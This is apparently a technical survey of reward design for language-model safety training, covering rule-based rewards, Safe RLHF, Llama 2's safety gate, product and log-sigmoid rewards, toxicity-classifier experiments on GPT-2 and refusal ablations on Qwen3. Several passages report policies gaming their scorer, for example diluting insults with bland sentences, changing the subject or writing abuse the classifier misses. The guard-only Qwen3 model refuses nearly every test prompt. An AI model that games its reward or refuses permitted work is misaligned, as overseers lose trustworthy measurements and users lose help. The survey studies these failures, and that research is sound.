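Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a way to calculate the weights at OpenAI instead of guessing them. They split a safety policy into propositions, short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acting as a grader answers yes or no for each proposition, and its probability of "yes" becomes a number φ. The total reward is

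R = R_pref + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_pref is the score from the preference reward model. Depending on whether the right answer is a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance, the sum has between 18 and 23 terms. Some of them are broader classes, such as "ideal", that combine several propositions.

To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as moralising, and a response with the forbidden content. The policy says how to rank them. The team then chose the weights that minimise a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

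max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response's total reward exceeds the worse one's by at least 1. Because the loss uses the total reward, the fitted weights account for the scores the preference reward model already gives the same responses, so a developer who replaces that model has to fit the weights again. There are so few weights that this takes minutes on a laptop.

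In the human evaluation, researchers judged responses to 283 prompts that should be answered and 70 that should be refused, without knowing which model had written each response. F1 is an average of the first two columns that falls sharply if either is low.

| Training data and reward | Responses free of forbidden content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
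| Helpfulness plus human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The model trained with rules clearly outscores the one trained on human safety data, but it leads the helpfulness-only model by only 1.3 points, and each of those two scores has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. The gap between the rules and helpfulness-only models is much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, which was not used in the reward, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2% with rules and 98.8% with human data.

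The human data may have performed poorly partly by accident. The first model the team trained on it refused every harmless test prompt. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the preference reward model learned to score refusals nearly as high as good answers. The team fixed the data before the comparison in the table, but a different mixture might have given a different gap. Mu and colleagues argue that rules avoid this problem because they penalise an unwarranted refusal directly whenever the policy produces one.

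They also ran tests that came closer to isolating the aggregation rule. When they set the class weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, the model refused more harmless prompts than with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten made it about as safe as the model trained on human data, with fewer needless refusals. When they removed the preference score on safety prompts and used only the rules, needless refusals rose slightly. Larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. The smallest grader judged propositions correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

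### A weight that adjusts itself

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, at Peking University, let the weight change during training. They begin with a limit on harm instead of a price for it: make responses as helpful as possible, provided that average harmfulness stays below a chosen level. In symbols,

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where R is the helpfulness reward, C a cost that is higher for more harmful responses, and d a number that makes the limit stricter as it grows.

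The cost needs a zero that separates harmful responses from harmless ones, and training only on comparisons doesn't provide one. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers which of two responses was more harmful, and whether each was harmful under any of 14 categories. Training on both answers gives a cost that ranks responses by harm and is positive for harmful ones. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness separately. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% when they had to weigh both in one verdict.

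A standard technique turns the limit into a penalty with a variable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises R − λC, and after each step the algorithm updates the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

with a small learning rate α. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When the policy is comfortably within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The algorithm also divides the combined reward by 1 + λ, which keeps its scale stable, and splits the KL penalty between the two objectives so that its price does not change with λ.

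A limit on the average cost allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones, as the three example responses show. In the part of the training that uses labels, the cost acts as the log-odds that a response is harmful, so A, B and C would cost −2.94, 2.20 and −4.60. If the average cost may not exceed zero, and the KL penalty is negligible, the most helpful policy within the limit gives the insulting reply, B, 57% of the time and the civil reply, A, 43%. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every response, but they limited the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter limit. In the second and third rounds of training they lowered the limit to −3. The best policy for the example would then give A 97% of the time, C 3% and B never.

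Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, cut the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The reduction in harmful responses reflects the whole programme, which included new comparisons and new reward and cost models in each round and, from the second round, prompts that researchers wrote to exploit the model's weaknesses.

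For comparison with the adaptive multiplier, the team also trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at each of seven values between 0.01 and 100. The high and low values improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models worse than the adaptive version. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same best policy, so the adaptive version's advantage must come from finding a good value without a search or from the path that training takes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it tested only seven values, with none between 2 and 5.

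Dai and colleagues also tried using a safety classifier's logits as the cost, which is close to using a toxicity classifier. Harmlessness improved much less than with their own cost model. This may be because yes-or-no labels don't show which of two harmful responses is worse, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Later work changes the limit or how to enforce it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model obeys its limit. The paper replaces the average with a condition that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of the changing multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model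 generates text.

### Llama 2's gate

Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, replaced addition with a switch. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each giving a score between 0 and 1. The combined reward for a response is

```
R_c = s   if the prompt is tagged as risky, or if s < 0.15
R_c = h   otherwise

final reward = whiten( logit( R_c ) )
```

The tag marks prompts that might provoke an unsafe response. For those prompts only the safety score counts, so a dangerous answer gets no reward for being useful. This gives safety absolute priority, and developers don't have to decide how many points of helpfulness one point of safety is worth.

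The threshold covers prompts without the tag, since a model can also write something unsafe in reply to an innocent question. Meta chose 0.15 based on the safety model's performance on Meta's own safety test set. At that threshold, 89% of the responses scoring below it were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and it caught 55% of all unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55). The choice favours avoiding false alarms over catching every unsafe response. On an untagged prompt, the 45% it misses would receive the helpfulness score.

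The classifier's precision would also fall wherever unsafe text is rarer than in the test set, for the same reason that Perspective's scores overstate toxicity. If half of the test responses were unsafe, precision would drop to about 8% in a setting where only one response in a hundred is unsafe.

The logit step reverses the sigmoid function, which removes the saturation near 0 and 1. Whitening then normalises the result. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. It fixed the penalty's coefficient β at 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

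For an ordinary prompt, A and C keep their helpfulness scores of 0.70 and 0.15, while B falls under the threshold and gets its safety score of 0.10, so A scores highest. If the prompt carries the tag, the scores are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.99, and C, the refusal, scores highest. C leads A by only 0.04 at first, but the logit step changes their scores to 4.60 and 2.94, which turns a slight preference for refusing into a much larger one. Other developers have countered this preference with a term that penalizes refusals, as in the hybrid reward of *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

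The threshold also makes the reward change abruptly. If the safety model had given B, the insulting reply, 0.16 instead of 0.10, it would have received its full helpfulness score of 0.95 and won on the ordinary prompt.

Meta took its safety score from a model trained on people's judgements of which response was safer, not from an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier. The training data combined Meta's own comparisons with a public set from Anthropic, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. The helpfulness data improved the model's accuracy when both responses were safe, where a toxicity classifier is little help in choosing between them. Even so, on Meta's safety test set the model agreed with the human choice 64.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the helpfulness model, at 62.8%. For pairs in which people saw a large difference, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%.

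The finished models were safer in Meta's tests, but the gate was one of many measures. Meta also fine-tuned on safe example answers, picked the best of several sampled responses for further fine-tuning, and trained the model to imitate the answers it gave under a safety instruction. Its safety experiments varied the amount of safety data and the presence of provocative prompts, but did not compare the gate with a weighted sum. The results therefore support the combination of measures without showing whether the gate was necessary.

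### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI used a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for a safety-related prompt as

r = h · s

with both scores between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases. In the example, A earns 0.665, B 0.095 and C 0.149. A response needs both qualities to score well, and there is no weight to tune. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.095 to the reward of A but only 0.01 to that of B, so training has little reason to make an abusive reply more useful.

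When a user asks for something dangerous, a plain product gives a bare refusal with no helpfulness a reward of zero, the same as full compliance with no safety. OpenAI avoided this tie by broadening the definition of h. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. If C had declined to write insults but suggested a way to complain to the sender's manager, its helpfulness might have risen to 0.60 and its reward to 0.594.

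Multiplying the helpfulness reward by the classifier's score also restricts which form of that score a developer can use. Multiplication works with probabilities but not with logit margins, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a response that was both unhelpful and toxic could earn a high reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same design, general training data and amount of safety training. The only difference was that one learned when to refuse and the other learned safe completion. Three to five outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 87% of the refusal-trained model's responses safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained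 model in 30%, and the rest were ties.

The production pair was o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, and GPT-5. The safety figures were 85% for o3 and 90% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also won on helpfulness, 56% to 32%. On 620 prompts connected with biological weapons risk, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the training method's effect.

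Comparing the controlled pair still can't isolate the effect of the product h · s, because safe-completion training also changed the supervised stage, where the model learned to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. A fair test of the formula would keep that stage the same and replace the product with a sum.

Some of the gain in helpfulness follows from how OpenAI defined it. On the automated scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and concrete alternatives score 3, so a model that learns to offer alternatives will almost automatically score higher on malicious prompts. The score on those prompts rose by more than a point. The reviewers' preference is stronger evidence because they chose between responses without using that scale.

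### A sum that works like "and"

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the aim that a response should be good in every respect, so a high helpfulness score should not make up for a safety failure. It derives its rule in three steps, using the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

Developers first define a response as good in some respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. A preference reward model gives the probability of this as σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid function and r and r_ref are the scores of the response and the reference. Subtracting r_ref gives the preference score a zero point, which it otherwise lacks.

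Second, they look for the reward that would make the best policy equal to the reference policy conditioned on the response being both helpful and safe. As with the log-probability form of the toxicity score, this reward is the logarithm of the probability of that condition, log P(helpful and safe).

Third, they assume that, for a given prompt and response, a judgement of helpfulness is independent of a judgement of safety. The probability of both is then the product of the two, and the reward becomes

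R = log σ(r_help − r_help,ref) + log σ(r_safe − r_safe,ref)

A toxicity classifier fits into this formula without a reference response, and the second term is then the log-probability form, log(1 − p).

One worked example compares a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both scores with a response that does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The plain sum of the scores is 4.39 for both responses, because the near-certain success offsets the probable failure. Under the log-sigmoid sum, the balanced response is favored by 0.81 / 0.4455, or about 1.8 to 1, at β = 1.

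The independence assumption could fail, since a person who receives an insulting draft may find it unhelpful because it is insulting. The assumption matters little for the email example. However the two judgements depend on each other, the probability of being good in both respects is between 0.65 and 0.70 for A, between 0.14 and 0.15 for C, and between 0.05 and 0.10 for B. The assumption would matter more for a response with a probability of 0.5 in each respect, because its probability of being good in both could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

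Treating h and s as these probabilities gives the last row of the table. Safe RLHF is not in the table because its weight depends on the state of training.

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, w = 1 | 1.65 | 1.05 | 1.14 | A |
| Sum, w = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.35 | B |
| Llama 2 gate, ordinary prompt, after logit | 0.85 | −2.20 | −1.73 | A |
| Llama 2 gate, tagged prompt, after logit | 2.94 | −2.20 | 4.60 | C |
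| Product | 0.665 | 0.095 | 0.149 | A |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.41 | −2.35 | −1.91 | A |

The product and the log-sigmoid sum always rank responses in the same order, but they change the model's probabilities by different amounts. At β = 1, the product multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 1.8, while the log-sigmoid sum multiplies it by 7.

Wang and colleagues compared their rule, a log-sigmoid sum, with a weighted sum on a small Google language model. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's public comparisons, ran PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty, and used the best of nine weights for the weighted sum. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the untuned model's typical response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum produced successful responses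 more often than the weighted sum.

The pattern of the gains supports their explanation. The new rule already beat the weighted sum when the policy stayed close to its starting point, where it had little room to exploit errors in the scorers. They attribute this early lead to the "and" effect. When the policy moved further away, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. Of all the comparisons here, this one comes closest to testing an aggregation rule alone, since both sides used the same policy, data and reward models. However, the judge was trained on the same comparison data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

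With the log-sigmoid sum, the developer must still choose the reference scores, which balance helpfulness against safety as a weight would. If the helpfulness reference is low, most responses already exceed it, so training concentrates on safety. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the level that a quarter of the untuned model's responses exceed. They also tested the two parts of their method separately on the helpfulness reward. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the shift is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than using the raw score. Without a reference, the reward levels off at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

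## Experiments that train on the toxicity score alone

In these experiments, a policy writes text, a toxicity classifier scores it, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. There is no helpfulness reward, so no aggregation rule affects the result, and the experiments directly test whether a policy can learn from a classifier's score. Researchers ran most of them between 2022 and 2024 on small models that only continue a given text, usually OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Hugging Face's detoxification example has the same design.

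### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Almost all of these experiments use the same test, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by collecting sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scoring them with Perspective and sampling 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt. The toxic wording usually falls in only one half, so about 77,000 of the 99,000 prompts score below 0.5.

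The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each one. The average maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Later studies added two measures of text quality, perplexity and diversity. Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text token by token, and a perplexity of 11 means that its predictions were as uncertain on average as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. Diversity is the number of different two-word or three-word sequences divided by the length of the text. Researchers need both measures because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has a low perplexity.

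The toxicity measures describe a model's worst output rather than its typical output. If a share q of continuations is toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − q)^25. A toxicity probability of 0.52, one published figure for GPT-2 Large, corresponds to a q of 2.9% if all prompts are equally likely to produce toxic continuations, and to a somewhat higher average q if they are not. Size alone did not reduce toxicity in 2020. On harmless prompts, Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.50 for GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

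### A classifier trained to recognise identities

Faal and colleagues wanted to detoxify a language model without discouraging it from writing about frequently insulted groups, such as Muslims or Black people. Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless sentences that name these groups, so a policy trained on such a classifier could earn more reward by no longer mentioning them.

The Reinforce-Detoxify method uses a classifier with six tasks. The classifier is a version of the compact language model BERT, trained on about 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw released in 2019. Two of the tasks are to decide whether a comment is toxic and to name the kind of toxicity. The other four are to identify any gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation that the comment mentions. The tasks share most of the network, and training it to recognise the group as well as the insult should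 make it less likely to treat a mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

The multitask classifier found 90% of the toxic comments and raised fewer false alarms than a version trained only on toxicity, which found 71%. Faal and colleagues did not train a policy with the toxicity-only version, so the experiment can't show whether the extra tasks changed what the policy writes.

The reward for a continuation y is the classifier's score minus the usual KL penalty, β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). Before each update, the algorithm subtracts the reward of the policy's greedy continuation, produced by always choosing the most probable next token. A sampled continuation therefore becomes more likely only if its reward is higher than the greedy continuation's. This baseline replaces the extra model that PPO normally needs to predict rewards.

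Faal and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as the policy and tested it with 20 continuations per prompt instead of 25. On 2,000 toxic prompts, the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.642 to 0.174 and the toxicity probability from 0.70 to 0.04. On 2,000 harmless prompts, the average maximum fell from 0.357 to 0.118 and the probability from 0.234 to 0.005. The best competing method, further training on non-toxic text, lowered the figures on toxic prompts only to 0.487 and 0.454.

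They also used prompts from Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders, ethnicities and religions. The toxicity probability fell for every group, from a range of 0.37–0.52 to 0.018–0.034. Perplexity stayed close to the original model's for most groups, but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion.

These results don't show whether the policy still writes about the groups, because changing the subject also lowers the score. In one published example, the prompt is "Two Asian girls are talking about", and the trained model continues with a film, its studio and the key players in the project. The continuation is clean but has little to do with the girls. When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the continuation of the same prompt ended in a repeated fragment ("cour cour cour"). A toxicity score doesn't discourage such text, because nothing in it is abusive.

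### Sorting samples instead of scaling rewards

PPO has many settings that researchers must tune. In 2022, Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark*, replaced it with ordinary language-model training in a repeated cycle:

1. The model writes a continuation for every training prompt, and Perspective scores it from 0 for toxic to 1 for non-toxic. The scored continuations join a growing pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by score and divides it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own reward token, an artificial word that goes in front of the prompt.
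3. The model learns to predict the texts in all five groups, each with its reward token, under a KL penalty.

The user puts the least toxic group's token before the prompt to get clean text. The algorithm samples with the same token in the next cycle, which adds cleaner text to the pool. The toxic samples remain useful because the model learns to associate them with a token that users won't put before their prompts.

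Sorting by the probability, the log-probability or the margin would produce the same five groups, because all three rank continuations in the same order. Like GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, sorting can exaggerate small differences. Once most of the pool is clean, the best two groups may differ by a hundredth of a point and still receive different tokens.

Quark's KL penalty also runs in the opposite direction from PPO's. It measures how badly the new model predicts the original model's text, so it penalizes the new model mainly for no longer producing text that the original would, whereas PPO's penalizes it mainly for producing text that the original would not.

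Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts and tested it on 10,000 harmless ones. PPO reduced the average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.218, and Quark reduced it to 0.196 with fewer parameters and a shorter training time. On story-writing prompts from a different dataset, average maximum toxicity was 0.572 for the original model, 0.234 for PPO and 0.193 for Quark. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the toxicity score, and the choice of algorithm made a small difference.

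### Rewards for each sentence

PPO usually gives one reward at the end of a text. If the text contains three sentences and one insult, the algorithm has to work out from many samples which sentence lowered the score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave a reward after every sentence instead. The reward is the change in Perspective's score:

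reward for sentence j = P(sentences 1 to j − 1) − P(sentences 1 to j)

where P is the toxicity of the text so far. Suppose a policy writes a civil opening, then an insult, then a neutral closing sentence:

| Sentence added | Toxicity of the text so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Civil opening | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Insult | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| Neutral closing | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The rewards add up to −0.50, the negative of the full text's toxicity score. This holds for any text if an empty text scores 0, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The usual reward for the whole text would be 1 − 0.50, or 0.50. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so they lead to the same best policy if later rewards aren't discounted. The sentence-level reward only moves the penalty to the sentence containing the insult.

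The closing sentence gets a reward of 0.10 because it dilutes the insult. A policy can therefore increase its reward by adding bland sentences after an abusive one. The whole-text reward has the same flaw, but the flaw is easier to see here.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large separately with the whole-text reward and with sentence-level rewards, and averaged the results of three training runs. They sampled only four continuations per prompt, each up to 48 tokens long, and reported the highest toxicity score of the four. The original model scored 0.192, the model trained on the whole-text reward 0.130, and the model trained on sentence-level rewards 0.081. Their perplexities were 9.58, 11.75 and 9.77, respectively. Toxicity fell much faster during training with sentence-level rewards. Since the two rewards have the same optimum, the gap is better evidence of faster learning than of a better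 final result, and the whole-text run might have caught up with more training. Sentence-level rewards require an extra request to Perspective for every sentence.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) makes the feedback denser with a second language model, which reads each continuation, marks the passages responsible for its toxicity, and gives the tokens in those passages their own reward. PPO then optimises the usual reward, 1 minus Perspective's score, plus half of the token rewards. Unlike Wu's, these extra rewards do not cancel out, so they can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning.

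With GPT-3.5 as the second model, GPT-2 Large reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.133 and a toxicity probability of 0.007. In Wu's test, Cao and colleagues' method scored 0.050, compared with 0.081 for sentence-level rewards. Rewarding the same share of tokens at random did not improve learning, so the location of the rewards matters. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 served as both policy and second model, the toxicity probability was 0.037, compared with 0.125 for ordinary PPO. The method still performed better after they counted the second model's computation.

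### The GPT-2 Large results side by side

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later competitor to PPO, learns from pairs of texts, one better than the other, and needs no reward during training. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) lists a DPO model next to the PPO and Quark results, which it takes from earlier work. The table lists each trained model with the base-model figures from the same publication.

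| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Different two-word sequences | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 2022 figures | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPO, 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark, 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Base model, 2025 figures | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
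| DPO, 2025 | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

DPO has the lowest toxicity of the three trained models, but it also started from a lower base. The reductions in average maximum toxicity, each relative to the method's own base model, were 59% for PPO, 63% for Quark and 53% for DPO, so DPO's was the smallest. The two base-model rows should describe the same model. Their toxicity scores likely differ because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, and Hartmann and colleagues report that many of the same texts scored lower afterward. Once Perspective closes, researchers will be unable to rescore all the outputs with one version of it.

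Retraining Perspective can't explain the gap in perplexity, because a different model measures perplexity. The two teams probably computed it differently. *TRACE Back from the Future* treats the low perplexities of PPO and Quark as signs of repetitive text because they are well below its base model's 25.57, but in the 2022 figures both are above the base model's 11.31. The remaining sign of repetition is a small drop in two-word diversity, from 0.85 to 0.80.

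The evidence against DPO is stronger because it doesn't depend on copied rows. With DPO, diversity fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 52.1 to 39.5. On Gemma-2B, a newer model from Google, DPO reduced the toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.06 and two-word diversity from 0.86 to 0.74.

Later work showed that a model can score this well without retraining. TRACE uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely the rest of the text is to be non-toxic, then adjusts the probability of each possible next token accordingly. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved this estimate and reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.152 and a toxicity probability of 0.015 on GPT-2 Large. Two-word diversity was 0.85, and generation took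 14% longer. Someone who only wants less toxic continuations from a small model now has little reason to use reinforcement learning.

### Adding a score for meaning

In a text-continuation task, only the KL penalty discourages a policy from writing something clean and irrelevant. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, studied a task that has a natural second score. Their models rewrite a toxic comment without the abuse but with the same meaning. The reward for a rewrite o of a comment s is

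R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

where NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, and Sim is a similarity score from a model that compares the meanings of sentences. With λ at 1, copying an abusive comment earns about 0 + 1, and an unrelated polite sentence earns about 1 + 0. A good rewrite might earn 0.95 + 0.80, so each of the two easy ways to cheat leaves reward unclaimed.

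Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a fifth of a dataset of human rewrites, after discarding pairs whose meanings differed too much. They then trained it with GRPO, using four candidate rewrites per comment. They graded the results with a toxicity classifier and a similarity model that were different from those in the reward, plus a classifier for grammatical fluency. The joint score multiplies the three results for each of 671 test comments and averages the products.

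| Rewrites by | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on all the human rewrites | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on a fifth, then GRPO | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% | 69.6 |

GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning is almost entirely in detoxification. Its fluency, which the reward does not include, is nearly five points lower. The model also has a higher joint score than the human writers, mostly because its rewrites are more similar to the originals. Higher similarity doesn't make a rewrite better, since a person who rephrases a whole sentence to remove an insult loses similarity even if the result reads well.

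Without the supervised stage, GRPO produced non-toxic rewrites for only 78% of the comments, and the model refused to rewrite 99 of the 671, compared with 278 for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues also found that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute mainly to a lack of such examples in the training data.

### The same scorer as reward and grader

These experiments show that a policy can learn from a toxicity score. Researchers reduced measured toxicity with several algorithms, without collecting any new human labels of toxicity. The set-up is convenient, so researchers still use it to test new training methods. *RL-IF* (2026) trains a 2.7-billion-parameter model on a classifier's score to test a way of estimating how much each training sample influences the result, and reports training more than three times faster than the standard procedure.

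The evidence that the text is less toxic to a human reader is much weaker. Lu, Wu and Cao all used Perspective for both the reward and the evaluation. Faal and colleagues trained their own classifier, but on Jigsaw's data, and then evaluated with Jigsaw's Perspective. If the policy learns to write abuse that Perspective misses, the reward and the final measurement both improve.

Perspective is less reliable on generated text than on web text, even when the generator wasn't trained against it. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements of 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the generated texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. With that error rate, Perspective can detect the large difference between the base model and PPO, but it can't establish that readers would notice the difference between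 PPO and Quark, whose toxicity probabilities correspond to about 0.18% and 0.14% of continuations. Of these four teams, only Lu and colleagues asked people to compare the toxicity of the outputs, and in most pairs the raters favoured neither Quark nor the base model.

Grading with a second classifier removes the direct circularity, but that classifier has to suit the text. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses the same hate-speech classifier as Hugging Face for the reward and a separate one, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, to grade 500 unseen prompts after every PPO step. The prefix "da" is the code for Danish, which suggests that the grader was trained on Danish text, while the prompts are in English. *Dr. Post-Training* says this grader also comes from Hugging Face's example. If that is right, Hugging Face's toxicity figures came from a different classifier than its reward did, contrary to what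 the default setting of its evaluation package implies, but they are no easier to interpret.

Results from GPT-2 are also weak evidence about chat assistants. The test prompts are half-sentences rather than requests, so the experiments can't show whether a policy refuses reasonable questions, and they don't measure whether the text is useful. The base models produce toxic text often enough to learn from, whereas an assistant with safety training rarely does. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input. A 20-token continuation fits within that limit, but in a typical chat answer, everything after about the first 80 words would have no effect on the reward.

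## Experiments that vary the penalty and measure refusals

In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran ablations on chat assistants, which, unlike the GPT-2 models, receive requests they can refuse. In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a system and compare the results. These teams changed the safety part of the reward and measured how often the trained model refused and how safe its answers were.

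### Two safety rewards for one model

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the clearest comparison. The Qwen Team used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter assistant that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first (thinking mode). The team trained it once with each of two rewards, both based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Here h is the helpfulness score from WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a preference reward model.

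```
guard-only reward = 1   if the reasoning and the answer are both "safe"
                    0   otherwise

hybrid reward = min(−10, h)   if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
                min(−5, h)    if the answer is a refusal
                h             otherwise
```

The guard-only reward counts "controversial" text as a failure. The hybrid reward's formula refers only to unsafe text, so it is unclear how controversial text is scored.

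The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and some disguised their purpose. The team discarded prompts whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 prompts for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers. Because the filter used only the untrained model's responses, it guarantees that each group contains both safe and unsafe responses only at the start of training.

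The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The outside graders were Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, which also detected refusals. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult ordinary requests.

| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
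| Direct, guard-only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 100% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only model is almost perfectly safe because it refuses almost everything in the test. The paper doesn't specify which prompts the refusal rate covers, so it's unclear how many of the refusals were unwarranted. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the direct-answer model must have refused at least 134 of the 210 harmless ones, since only 2,000 were harmful. If it covers only the harmful prompts, most of the refusals may have been appropriate.

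The guard-only model did not learn to refuse everything, though. It scored 19.5% on a mathematics competition, compared with 19.1% before training, so it still attempted the problems. Its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one point when it answered directly. It probably learned to refuse requests that resemble the training prompts, and general ability tests contain few of those.

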